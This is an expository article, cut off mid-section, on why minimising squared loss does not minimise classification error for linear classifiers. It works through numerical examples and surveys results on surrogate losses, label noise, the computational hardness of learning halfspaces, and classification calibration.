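# Squared loss and classification error: why minimising one does not minimise the other, and what this does to generalisation bounds

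## What is minimised, what is counted, and on which points

In machine learning, a binary classifier is a rule that gives each input one of two labels, such as important or unimportant for an e-mail. A learning algorithm builds the rule from training points, which are examples with known labels, and people then use it to label new inputs. They usually judge the rule by how often it is wrong, but the algorithm usually minimises a smooth penalty, such as the squared difference between the model's numerical output and a number that stands for the label. Statistical learning theory studies to what extent a low penalty on the training points leads to few mistakes on new ones.

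This practice is common. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, uses the electron-or-proton task as its first example. The neural network is trained on squared error instead of the "obvious" penalty, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A threshold then turns the network's output into a decision, and the decisions are tested on data kept apart from training. *Linear Classifiers* (2018), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, gives the example of Gmail, which uses regression, the fitting of numbers, to pick out important e-mails.

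### Scores, margins and losses

Let the two labels be y = +1 and y = −1, and let x be the list of numbers, called features, that describes an input. A linear classifier has one weight for each feature and computes the weighted sum

f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

This number is the score, and its sign is the predicted label. The boundary between the two predictions is the set of points with score zero. One feature has the same value for every input, so the boundary does not have to pass through the origin.

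The margin of a point is m = y f(x), the score multiplied by the true label. It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when the prediction is wrong. For example, a score of −0.7 gives a margin of 0.7 if the label is −1 and −0.7 if the label is +1. Dividing the margin by the norm (length) of w gives a signed distance to the boundary. The division is needed because doubling all the weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction.

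The 0-1 loss of a point is 1 if m ≤ 0 and 0 if m > 0. We count a score of exactly zero, which has no sign, as an error whichever label is true, following *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012).

The squared loss is (y − f(x))². At first sight it has little to do with margins, but a short identity, which He (2021) gives in the lecture slides *Loss Functions*, puts it in the same terms. Since y² = 1, the score f equals y·(yf), that is, ym. Hence

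(y − f)² = (y − ym)² = y²(1 − m)² = (1 − m)².

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is the penalty behind the support vector machine, a standard method for training classifiers. It falls in a straight line until the margin reaches 1 and is zero from there on. Four margins are enough to show how the losses differ:

| Margin m | Prediction | 0-1 loss | Squared loss (1 − m)² | Hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
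| −1 | wrong | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | on the boundary, counted as wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The point in the last row, with margin 3, is on the correct side and far from the boundary, yet its squared loss is 4, the same as for a misclassified point with margin −1. This is because squared loss depends on how far the margin is from 1 in either direction. The UBC slides give a more extreme example for a point labelled +1, where an incorrect score of −0.8 has a squared loss of 3.24, while a correct score of +100 has a squared loss of 9,801. The slides describe the second prediction as "too right".

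Sources scale the squared loss differently. Duarte and colleagues code their labels as 0 and 1 rather than ±1, which halves every residual and divides the squared loss by four, so an average of 0.02 becomes 0.005. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, multiplies the square by ½. Neither choice changes which classifier is best, but both change the constants in any inequality between squared loss and 0-1 loss.

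A surrogate loss is a loss that an algorithm minimises in place of the 0-1 loss. Squared loss and hinge loss are both surrogates. Both are convex, meaning that their graphs never bend downwards, so with a linear classifier an algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. The 0-1 error is hard to minimise directly for two reasons. It is flat almost everywhere, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and gives no information about which direction would reduce it. Minimising it is also NP-hard in general, even for linear rules, so no known method is fast on every data set.

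### The population and the best possible rule

Suppose the training points and future points are drawn independently from the same probability distribution over pairs (x, y). The risk of a classifier under a given loss is its expected loss over that distribution. Because the distribution is unknown, the risk can't be computed, but the empirical risk, which is the average of the same loss over the n training points, can be. Under the 0-1 loss, the risk is the probability of mislabelling a fresh point, and the empirical risk is the fraction of training points the classifier gets wrong. "0-1 error" can mean either, so it matters whether the term refers to the training points or to the whole distribution.

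Even with perfect knowledge of the population, the error may not be zero, because the same x can occur with both labels. For example, a recipient may act on one of two e-mails with identical features and ignore the other. We write η(x) = P(y = +1 | x) for the probability that an input with features x has the label +1. If η(x) = 0.7, the better prediction is +1, and it will be wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes rule predicts +1 where η(x) is above ½ and −1 where it is below. Because this is the better prediction at every x, no classifier has a lower 0-1 error on the population.

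A classifier's excess 0-1 risk is its error rate minus that of the Bayes rule, which is the lowest any classifier can reach. If the Bayes rule errs on 10% of the population and a classifier errs on 13%, the classifier's excess 0-1 risk is 3 percentage points. Similarly, a function's excess squared risk is its squared risk minus the lowest squared risk that any function can reach.

### Two gaps

The loss used in training and the loss used in testing are separate choices, as Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, stress. So are the points. Together the two choices give four numbers for any one classifier:

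| | Training points | Unseen points |
|---|---|---|
| **Squared loss** | the average that training minimises | squared risk on the population |
| **0-1 error** | fraction of training points misclassified | the probability of a mistake on a new point, which the user cares about |

Training reduces the squared loss on the training points (top left cell), but the user wants few mistakes on new points (bottom right cell). The rows are separated by the loss gap, since a small squared loss does not necessarily mean few mistakes. There is also a sample gap between the columns. The algorithm chose its weights using the training points, so its results on those points tend to be too optimistic, and Duarte and colleagues note that the loss on fresh test data is often larger.

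A proof that starts from the squared loss on the training points and ends with a statement about classification errors on new points needs two steps, which can come in either order. It can use the squared loss to bound the number of training errors and then extend that bound to new points, or it can bound the squared risk on the population first and use that to bound the classification risk. A proof that takes only one of these steps bounds either the training errors or the population squared risk. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which an algorithm minimises a surrogate risk and then thresholds the score at zero, and treats the link from surrogate risk to classification risk as still needing verification.

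An easier way to estimate the bottom right cell is to hold back some labelled points from training and count the classifier's mistakes on them. Practitioners do this, and for a single finished classifier it is hard to beat. However, it uses up labelled data and does not explain why minimising squared loss should have produced a good classifier.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, identify three sources of error: the finite sample, the surrogate, and the limits of the class of functions from which the algorithm chooses. The table has gaps only for the first two because it follows a single classifier. The limits of the class matter when that classifier is compared with the Bayes rule, or with the best linear classifier the algorithm could have picked.

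### A simple bridge, and why it is weak

Crossing the loss gap in one direction takes two lines. If m ≤ 0, then 1 − m is at least 1, and so is its square, while the 0-1 loss is exactly 1. If m > 0, the 0-1 loss is 0, and a square is never negative. Squared loss is therefore at least as large as 0-1 loss at every single point, and the order survives averaging:

0-1 error ≤ squared risk.

This holds on the training points and on the population alike. (The same argument works for the hinge loss.)

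The inequality is true but often nearly useless. A model whose weights are all zero has learned nothing and outputs 0 for every input. Its squared risk is already (1 − 0)² = 1, so the inequality only limits its error to at most 100%. A model with squared risk 0.9 has learned something, but the inequality still allows it to be wrong nine times out of ten. The inequality guarantees fewer mistakes than tossing a coin only when the squared risk is below 0.5.

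Noise in the labels makes matters worse. Take a population in which η(x) = 0.9 everywhere. Always predicting +1 is then the Bayes rule, and it errs on 10% of points. The score with the lowest squared risk is 0.8 at every x, and that squared risk is

0.9 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.1 × (1 + 0.8)² = 0.036 + 0.324 = 0.36.

No function has a lower squared loss, so in this population the inequality cannot guarantee an error below 36%, even for a classifier that makes the best possible prediction at every point.

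A low classification error does not guarantee a low squared risk either. A classifier with margin 3 on every point makes no mistakes but has a squared risk of 4, four times that of the model that always outputs 0. Dividing all the weights by 3 fixes this by bringing every margin to 1. When some margins are 0.1 and others 3, no rescaling can bring them all to 1, since the same factor applies to every point. Minimising squared loss then means accepting more loss on some points to reduce it on others, and the resulting classifier need not be the one with the fewest errors.

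### A running example

Suppose a firm trains a linear filter for important e-mails on 100,000 labelled messages. Each input vector contains ten measured features and a constant, so the filter has 11 parameters. The firm scales the features so that every input vector, including the constant, has norm at most 1. The constant is therefore a fixed number below 1, say 0.5. Before looking at the data, the firm also decides to consider only weight vectors of norm at most 5. It then minimises the mean squared loss over those vectors and gets 0.02.

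The inner product of a vector of norm at most 5 with one of norm at most 1 lies between −5 and 5, so no message can have a squared loss above (1 + 5)² = 36. That is 1,800 times the training average, so a few messages with large losses could add a lot to the squared risk on the population. A margin of 1 corresponds to a distance of at least 1/5 from the boundary. The firm fixed the limit of 5 in advance, which matters because a limit chosen after seeing the fitted weights would depend on the sample, and a guarantee that assumes a fixed limit would not cover it without modification.

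The total squared loss on the training messages is 100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000. Every misclassified message contributes at least 1 to that total, so the filter gets at most 2,000 messages wrong, or 2%. This bound is informative because the squared loss is small. The true count could still be much lower: if every message had a margin of about 0.86, the mean squared loss would be about 0.02 with no errors. The firm does not need this bound for its own training messages, since it can count the mistakes directly.

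The firm cannot tell from counting mistakes whether another linear filter would have made fewer. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) gives a method that finds the minimum number of mistakes exactly, in time that grows as N^(D+1) for N points in D dimensions. With 100,000 messages and ten measured features, that is on the order of 10⁵⁵ steps, ignoring constant factors. The search is easy only when some linear filter classifies every training message correctly.

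The firm would most like an upper limit, stated with 95% confidence, on the filter's 0-1 error on the population, because that would tell it how the filter will do on future messages. The 95% refers to the random choice of sample. If many firms each drew their own 100,000 messages from the same population and followed the same procedure, at least 95% of them would compute a correct limit. The 2% figure is not such a limit, because it covers only messages the filter has already seen.

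### Three views of the loss gap

Researchers have reached three different conclusions about how much harm the loss gap does. Ben-David and colleagues show that for any convex surrogate there are data on which some linear rule makes very few mistakes, while the linear rule that minimises the surrogate gets almost everything wrong. Bartlett and colleagues show that the gap does no harm when the class of functions is rich enough and the surrogate is classification-calibrated, meaning that its minimiser over all functions has the same sign as the Bayes rule. Squared loss meets this condition. Muthukumar and colleagues find that the choice of training loss matters little when parameters far outnumber data, since in a linear model with Gaussian features and enough surplus parameters, minimising squared loss or hinge loss produces the same classifier with high probability.

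## The view that the mismatch can ruin a linear classifier

Least squares, the method that minimises squared loss, can misclassify a point that another linear rule gets right. This can happen with only four points on a line. The points at x = −1 and x = 0 have the label −1, and the points at x = 1 and x = 10 have the label +1. Any boundary between 0 and 1 classifies all four correctly.

### An easy point that moves the boundary

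A least-squares line passes through the point of averages. The four inputs average 2.5 and the four labels average 0, so the line crosses zero at x = 2.5. Its slope is the sum of (x − 2.5)y, which is 12, divided by the sum of (x − 2.5)², which is 77. The fitted score is therefore

f(x) = (12/77)(x − 2.5).

The point at x = 1 gets a score of −0.23, so the rule predicts −1 there and is wrong on one point in four. The table compares this line with the best line whose boundary is at 0.5, which is f(x) = (12/93)(x − 0.5). Entries are rounded.

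| x | Label | Least-squares score | Squared loss | Score with boundary at 0.5 | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −0.55 | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.65 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.39 | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.88 |
| 1 | +1 | −0.23 | 1.52 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 10 | +1 | 1.17 | 0.03 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 2.13 | | 2.45 |

The second line makes no mistakes but has the larger loss. Moving its boundary elsewhere between 0 and 1 does not change this. Among lines that cross zero at x = c, the lowest total loss is 4 − 144/(77 + 4(c − 2.5)²), which grows as c moves away from 2.5. Every line without mistakes therefore has a total loss above 2.32.

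This happens because squared loss penalises correct classifications with margins above 1. The line f(x) = 2x − 1 classifies all four points correctly with margins of at least 1, but it gives the point at x = 10 a score of 19, where the squared loss is 18² = 324. A flatter line avoids that large loss but gives small scores to the difficult points near the boundary. Without the point at x = 10, least squares gives f(x) = x − 1/3, which has its boundary at x = 1/3 and classifies the three remaining points correctly.

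If the fourth point is at t instead of 10, the boundary is at t/4, so the rule gets x = 1 wrong once t reaches 4. The fourth point is already the easiest of the four to classify, and increasing t makes it easier still, but also moves the boundary further right. Hinge loss does not have this problem, because it is zero at all four points for the line 2x − 1.

### Mistakes far from the boundary

A second mechanism affects hinge loss as well, and in fact every convex loss. Ben-David and colleagues demonstrate it with four groups of points on a line. A small fraction of the points are far out and have the wrong label for their side, and the rest are at a distance M from zero. With 10% of the points far out, the groups are:

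| Share of points | x | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1 | +1 |
| 5% | 1 | −1 |
| 45% | M | +1 |
| 45% | −M | −1 |

The rule that predicts +1 to the right of zero is wrong only on the far points, so an error of 10% is possible. The groups mirror each other, so the least-squares line goes through the origin and has the form f(x) = wx. Its weight is the average of xy divided by the average of x²:

w = (0.9M − 0.1)/(0.9M² + 0.1).

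The weight changes sign at M = 1/9. At M = 0.2 the weight is 0.59, and the classifier is as good as a linear rule can be here. At M = 0.1 the weight is −0.09, so the classifier predicts −1 to the right of zero. It gets the far points right and every near point wrong, and its error is 90%.

Hinge loss flips at the same place. For w between −1 and 1/M no margin exceeds 1, so the average hinge loss is

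0.9(1 − Mw) + 0.1(1 + w) = 1 + (0.1 − 0.9M)w.

If M is above 1/9, the hinge loss falls as w grows, reaching its minimum at w = 1/M, which has the correct sign. If M is below 1/9, the loss falls as w decreases, reaching its minimum at w = −1. At M = 0.1, this minimum is 0.99, slightly below the loss of 1 at w = 0.

The same calculation covers any convex loss φ whose slope at margin 0 is negative. At w = 0 the average loss has slope φ′(0)(0.9M − 0.1), which is positive when M is below 1/9. The average loss therefore falls as w drops below zero, and because it is convex, its minimum is at a negative w.

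The classifier fails because, near w = 0, a convex loss weights each point in proportion to its distance from the boundary, while the 0-1 loss counts every point once. At M = 0.1, a far point counts as much as ten near ones, so the 10% of points that are far out outweigh the 90% that are near. If only 1% of the points are far out, the flip happens when M is below 1/99, and the error is then 99%. Shrinking the far groups further can bring the error as close to 100% as one likes.

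A failure this large shows up in the training loss. The 0-1 error is never above the average squared loss, so an error of 90% means the average squared loss is at least 0.9. In the example with M = 0.1 it is 0.999, almost the same as for a model that always outputs 0. The firm with the e-mail filter, whose average was 0.02, can therefore rule out a failure this large on its training messages, though its error on them could still be as high as 2%.

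### How bad it can be when a margin exists

In that construction, the near points are much closer to the boundary than the far ones. Ben-David and colleagues next ask what happens if some linear rule classifies almost all points correctly and by a clear margin. Suppose every input has norm at most 1 and the rule's weight vector has norm at most B. A point with margin 1 is then at least 1/B from the boundary. The rule's margin error ν is the fraction of points with margin below 1, including those classified correctly but too close to the boundary.

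Their error guarantee for a loss is the worst 0-1 error that a linear minimiser of that loss can have on any population where some linear rule with norm at most B has margin error at most ν. Lower values are better.

For hinge loss the guarantee is at most (B + 1)ν. The proof is short if the constant is one of the features, so that every score of the good rule is between −B and B:

1. Wherever the good rule has margin 1 or more, its hinge loss is zero.
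2. On the remaining fraction of points, which is at most ν, its margin is at least −B, so its hinge loss is at most 1 + B. Its average hinge loss is therefore at most (B + 1)ν.
3. The hinge minimiser has an average hinge loss no larger than that, and its 0-1 error is no larger than its average hinge loss.

The same proof fails for squared loss at the first step, because a correct prediction with a large margin can have a loss of up to (B − 1)².

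Ben-David and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which show how high the classification error can be after minimising each loss. The last column of the table uses ν = 0.00001 and B = 1000, so some linear rule is wrong on at most one point in 100,000.

| Loss | Worst-case 0-1 error | At ν = 0.00001, B = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | at most (B + 1)ν | at most 1.0% |
| Any convex loss | at least min(ν(B + 1)/2, 1/2) | at least 0.5% |
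| Squared | at least min(ν(B − 1)²/128, 1/8) | at least 7.8% |
| Exponential, e^(−m) | at least min(ν(e^B − 1)/(2(e² − 1)), 1/8) | at least 12.5% |

Therefore, no convex loss can improve on hinge loss by more than a factor of about two in the worst case. Squared loss is worse because its penalty grows with the square of the distance, and exponential loss is even worse.

A small example shows why even minimising hinge loss can raise the error by a factor of order B. Suppose 94% of the points are at x = 0.1 with label +1, 5% are at x = −0.1 with label −1, and 1% are at x = −1 with label +1. The rule f(x) = 10x is wrong only on the last 1%, but its hinge loss on each of those points is 11, so its average loss is 0.11. The constant score f(x) = 1 is wrong on the 5%, with a loss of 2 on each of those points, so its average loss is 0.10. This constant minimises the hinge loss, but its error is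 5%, although 1% is possible.

The lower bound for squared loss exceeds the upper bound for hinge loss only when B is above about 131. For the e-mail filter, with B = 5, the squared-loss formula gives ν/8, which is useless. But squared loss can still fail when B is modest, because the formula leaves out the first mechanism, which needs no mislabelled points. Suppose half the points are at x = 0 with label −1, 10% are at x = 0.4 and 40% at x = 1, both with label +1. The rule f(x) = 5x − 1 classifies every point correctly with margin at least 1, so ν = 0 and B = 5. Least squares puts the boundary at the average input, 0.44, and so misclassifies the 10% of points at x = 0.4.

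Sampling error could change the ranking of the losses, since an algorithm can sometimes estimate the minimiser of squared loss from fewer points. Ben-David and colleagues argue that this does not change the ranking in high dimensions, where the sampling error for both losses is of order B²/n for n training points. They leave low dimensions, where squared loss may gain more, to a more careful analysis.

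### A slip about separable data

Data are separable when some linear rule classifies every point correctly. Ben-David and colleagues state that minimising a convex loss on separable data never leads to a mistake if and only if the loss is differentiable at margin m = 0 and has a negative slope there. Squared loss, (1 − m)², meets this condition because its slope at m = 0 is −2. But least squares misclassifies a point in the four-point example, even though the data are separable, so the statement is false.

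The condition comes from Bartlett and colleagues, who use it to characterise classification-calibrated losses when minimising over all functions. Those functions include ones that pass through all four labels exactly, which a straight line cannot do.

For linear rules, whether the mismatch causes errors on separable data depends on how the loss behaves at large margins. If a convex loss φ has negative slope at 0 and falls to zero at large margins, any minimiser of the average loss on a finite separable sample classifies every point in it correctly. This is because multiplying the weights of a separating rule by a large enough number brings the average loss as close to zero as one likes, while a rule that misclassifies even one of n points has an average loss of at least φ(0)/n. Exponential and logistic loss have no exact minimiser on separable data, but any rule with a low enough loss makes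 no mistakes on the sample. The argument does not apply to squared loss, which rises again once the margin passes 1.

The condition is not necessary either. A counterexample is the loss that equals 1 at margin 0, has slope −2 below 0 and slope −1 between 0 and 1, and is zero from 1 on. This loss is convex and has no derivative at 0, yet minimising it on separable data never leads to a mistake. None of this affects the error guarantees with ν above zero, because their proofs do not use the statement.

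### Random mistakes in the labels

The labelling errors on the far points in the construction look designed to cause trouble. Convex losses might work better when the errors are random. Suppose the true labels are separable with a margin, and each label is then flipped independently with the same probability η < ½.

Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, restate their 2010 theorem on this case. It covers losses that are convex, have a continuous slope that is negative at margin 0, never increase with the margin, and fall to zero at large margins. Exponential and logistic loss meet these conditions. For any such loss and any η, there are three points in the unit disc, separable with some margin, on which the minimiser under the flipped labels has an error of ½ against the true labels.

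Squared loss is not on the list, because it increases beyond margin 1. It too can have an error of ½ on three separable points, but random label flips are not the cause. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, prove that uniform label noise leaves the least-squares classifier's predictions unchanged. If each label y is flipped with probability η, the noisy label averages (1 − η)y − ηy = (1 − 2η)y. Least-squares weights are linear in the labels, so noise multiplies them by (1 − 2η), which is positive for η < ½, and no score changes sign. In a finite sample the result holds only approximately, because the share of labels flipped varies by chance across the data.

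Other papers have often stated Long and Servedio's theorem more broadly than it was proved. *What killed the Convex Booster ?* (2022) collects such descriptions, including one that calls any method based on a convex surrogate "inherently ill-suited to random label noise". Least squares is a counterexample, since uniform label noise does not change its classifier.

Noise tolerance in this sense only means that the noise does no further harm. In the four-point example, flipping 10% of the labels at random would multiply the slope by 0.8 on average and leave the boundary at 2.5, still on the wrong side of x = 1. Without a constant feature, squared loss can do as badly as the losses in the theorem. Suppose a quarter of the points are at (1, 0), a quarter at (0.05, 0.25) and half at (0.05, −0.05), all with label +1. The weight vector (1, 0) classifies them all correctly, but least squares gives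 the last group a score of about −0.05, so it misclassifies half the points even with clean labels. Manwani and Sastry also show that the tolerance is lost when the noise rate varies from point to point, since the factor (1 − 2η) then no longer cancels.

Long and Servedio make the same objection to the "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, which other researchers had proposed because random label noise does not affect its minimiser. When the norm is limited, the minimiser points in the direction of the average of yx. For example, a data set might have only +1 labels, with a quarter of the data at (1, 0), a quarter at about (0.05, 0.999), and half at (0.05, −0.1). The weight vector (1, 0) classifies all of it correctly. The average is about (0.288, 0.200), which gives the third point a score of −0.006, so half the data is misclassified even without noise. The unhinged loss has a negative slope at 0, so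 this is another case in which that slope does not prevent mistakes on separable data when the norm is limited.

### Doing without the surrogate

One reply to all this is that the surrogate is to blame and a learner should work on the 0-1 error directly. The difficulty is computing time: *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) traces the NP-hardness of finding the best half-space for noisy labels to Johnson and Preparata in 1978. (A half-space is the region on one side of a linear boundary, and the literature uses the word for linear classifiers.)

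Finding even a mediocre linear rule can be hard. In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) consider data on which an "and" of several yes-or-no features is right on nearly all points. Such a rule is itself a half-space, because one can add up the features and check whether the total is high enough. They prove that it is still NP-hard to find a half-space that is right on slightly more than half the points.

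These results concern proper learning, in which the algorithm must output a linear rule. An improper learner may output any classifier that does about as well as the best linear rule. There is evidence that this problem is also hard, though it relies on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) shows that if a certain problem about random logical formulas is hard, no efficient learner can keep its error within a constant factor of the best linear rule's. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, shows that improper learning is hard if problems such as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, are hard.

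A margin helps, but learning can still take a very long time when the margin is small. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan (2010), in *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss*, give an algorithm whose 0-1 error exceeds that of the best rule in their class by at most ε. Its running time is polynomial in exp(L log(L/ε)), where L is roughly one over the margin. For ε = 0.01, this exponential is about 3 × 10¹³ when L = 5 and 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ when L = 1000. They also prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that no algorithm can achieve this error guarantee in time polynomial in L.

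The remaining hope is a fast algorithm that does not match the best rule but has a better worst case than any convex surrogate. In 2011 Long and Servedio, in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, found one. They write γ for the margin as a distance, so γ corresponds to 1/B. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws about log(1/γ) random half-spaces and takes a majority vote among them. Most such votes are useless, but a small share are slightly better than chance.
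2. It repeats this many times and keeps the vote with the fewest mistakes on sample points.
3. A boosting procedure, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, reweights the points and calls for new votes. It limits how much weight any single point can get, so a few bad points cannot dominate.

The resulting learner tolerates a higher rate of adversarial noise than any linear learner that minimises one of the usual decreasing convex surrogates. The gain is a factor of order √log(1/γ), which is about 2.6 at γ = 0.001, ignoring constants. Ben-David and colleagues quote it without the square root. The learner is improper because it outputs a vote over many half-spaces.

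Ben-David and colleagues left open whether a proper learner could also beat the surrogates in polynomial time. A theorem in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) implies that it can. The paper gives a proper learner with error at most α times the best margin error, plus ε. Its running time is polynomial in the dimension times (1/ε) raised to a power of order 1/(αγ)², up to logarithmic factors. With α = 0.1/γ = 0.1B, the power is constant, so the running time is polynomial. The error is then at most 0.1Bν + ε, whereas any convex surrogate can be forced up to an error of about 0.5Bν.

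The improvement is only a constant factor, and it matters more in principle than in practice because the constant power is on the order of 100. Matching the √log(1/γ) gain with this theorem would require a power that grows with log(1/γ), so the running time would no longer be polynomial. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that proper learners cannot get α down to a constant in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists think is false. They leave open whether α could be as low as √(1/γ), which at γ = 0.001 would mean a factor of about 32 instead of 1,000.

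### Assumptions that make the problem easier

More recent work mostly gets better guarantees by assuming something about the noise or the inputs.

One such assumption is Massart noise, in which each label is wrong with a probability that may depend on x but never exceeds a limit η below ½. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) equivalently describes an adversary who chooses which labels to flip among a randomly selected fraction η of the points.

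Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, learn half-spaces under Massart noise with a sequence of convex losses. They start from a loss equal to |w·x| times (1 − η) if the prediction is wrong, and |w·x| times −η if it is right. The factor |w·x| makes points far from the boundary count more. Dividing by it would give the 0-1 error minus η, but that function is not convex. To reduce this effect while keeping the loss convex, they divide instead by |v·x|, where v is the weight vector from the previous step, with a lower limit on the divisor. The loss remains convex in w because v is fixed during the step, and it approximates the 0-1 error because v is close to the current w.

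The method reaches an error of η + ε with about 1/(γ²ε²) sample points, where earlier fast methods needed about 1/(γ⁴ε³). For γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, that is 250,000 points instead of 625 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee can still be far above the best possible error, because η is the maximum noise rate and the best possible error is the average noise rate. If 1% of messages have a noise rate of 30% and the rest have none, the best rule misclassifies 0.3% of messages, while the guarantee is just over 30%. Diakonikolas and Zarifis cite strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better than η + ε in general.

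The noise can also be arbitrary if the inputs follow a convenient distribution. Zheng (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals*, gives a polynomial-time proper learner that needs no margin and whose error is at most a constant times that of the best half-space, plus ε. The inputs must have a log-concave density, which has a single peak and thin tails, as a Gaussian does. The clumps of points in the Ben-David construction do not have such a density, and neither do yes-or-no e-mail features. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) gives a separate method for inputs made up entirely of two-valued features.

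Even for Gaussian inputs, it takes a long time to find a classifier whose error is within a small additive amount of the best half-space's error, with no constant factor multiplying that error. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) reports that the best running time is the dimension raised to a power of order 1/α², where α is now the permitted excess error, and that nearly matching lower bounds exist. For an excess of 1%, that power is of order 10,000. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends the hardness result to boundaries that pass through the origin, assuming that a standard cryptographic problem is hard.

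Convex surrogates are still useful in this work. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) fits a polynomial by minimising a form of logistic loss, uses the polynomial's gradients to find the relevant directions, and then makes a finite list of half-spaces in those directions. The surrogate narrows the search, but its minimiser is not the final classifier.

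None of these guarantees applies if the assumption about the inputs is false, and a user can rarely rule that out. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) belongs to a line of work that combines the learner with a test that uses the sample to check the learner's assumptions.

One can also keep the convex loss but allow functions that are not linear in the original features. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *The complexity of learning halfspaces using generalized linear methods*, study kernel methods, which fit a linear function of a very large set of derived features. They show that for any convex loss at least as large as the 0-1 loss, including squared loss, an efficient method of this kind cannot have a worst-case factor much below 1/γ, whichever derived features it uses. With a rich enough kernel, the factor tends to 1 as the sample grows, but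 in the worst case, getting it below 2 requires a number of training points exponential in 1/γ.

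## The view that the mismatch vanishes when the model class is rich enough

Every failure in the previous section depends on the scores being linear. A linear score cannot change at one input without changing at others, so an algorithm may accept the wrong sign at some points to reduce its loss elsewhere. An algorithm that could choose the score at each input separately would never have to do this. Zhang, in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (2004), and Bartlett and colleagues study this case. They allow every function from inputs to scores and work with the population instead of a sample. They bound how far a classifier's classification error can exceed that of the Bayes rule when its surrogate risk is close to the lowest possible.

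### The best score at a single input

Take one input whose label is +1 with probability η, and give it the score s. Its expected squared loss is

η(1 − s)² + (1 − η)(1 + s)² = (s − (2η − 1))² + 4η(1 − η).

Only the first term depends on s, and it is zero at s = 2η − 1. This score is positive when η is above ½ and negative when η is below ½, so its sign matches the Bayes rule's prediction. At η = 0.7, the best score is 0.4 and the expected loss is 0.84, all of it due to label noise.

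Zhang works out the best scores for other surrogates too. They differ in size but agree in sign:

| Loss | Best score | At η = 0.55 | At η = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, (1 − m)² | 2η − 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | the sign of 2η − 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential, e^(−m) | ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) | 0.10 | 1.47 |
| Logistic, ln(1 + e^(−m)) | ln(η/(1 − η)) | 0.20 | 2.94 |

With squared loss, one can recover the probability η from the score s, since η = (s + 1)/2. Hinge loss gives the same score to an input that is barely more likely to be positive and to one that is almost certainly positive. Zhang considers this a serious drawback of support vector machines when users need to know how likely a prediction is to be correct.

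### Calibration and the ψ-transform

A real algorithm only gets close to the lowest surrogate risk, so it matters how much surrogate loss a wrong sign costs. Let φ be the surrogate, as a function of the margin. At an input with probability η, the conditional risk of a score s is ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s). Bartlett and colleagues compare two numbers:

- H(η) is the lowest conditional risk that any score can reach.
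- H⁻(η) is the lowest conditional risk among scores that are zero or have the opposite sign to the Bayes rule.

A loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) whenever η ≠ ½. For squared loss, the best score without the right sign is 0, so H⁻(η) = 1. Since H(η) = 4η(1 − η), the difference H⁻(η) − H(η) is (2η − 1)², which is positive unless η = ½, so squared loss is classification-calibrated.

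For convex losses, calibration is equivalent to the condition from the previous section, a negative derivative at margin 0. The condition implies calibration because the conditional risk has slope (2η − 1)φ′(0) at s = 0. If φ′(0) is negative and η is above ½, this slope is negative, so some positive score has a lower risk than 0 and, by convexity, than every negative score.

A kink at 0 can make a loss uncalibrated even if the loss decreases everywhere. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2m) for m ≤ 0 and e^(−m) for m > 0. At η = 0.4, the conditional risk is 1 at score 0, 1.03 at −0.1 and 1.09 at 0.1. The minimum is at exactly 0 for this and every other η between ⅓ and ⅔. The minimising score therefore doesn't indicate which label is more likely when that label is less than twice as likely as the other.

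The number 2η − 1 also measures what a wrong prediction costs in 0-1 error. At η = 0.7 the wrong prediction errs 70% of the time instead of 30%, a difference of 0.4. Write θ for this difference, |2η − 1|. The ψ-transform of a loss gives the smallest excess surrogate risk that can go with an excess error of θ. For a convex calibrated loss it is

ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2).

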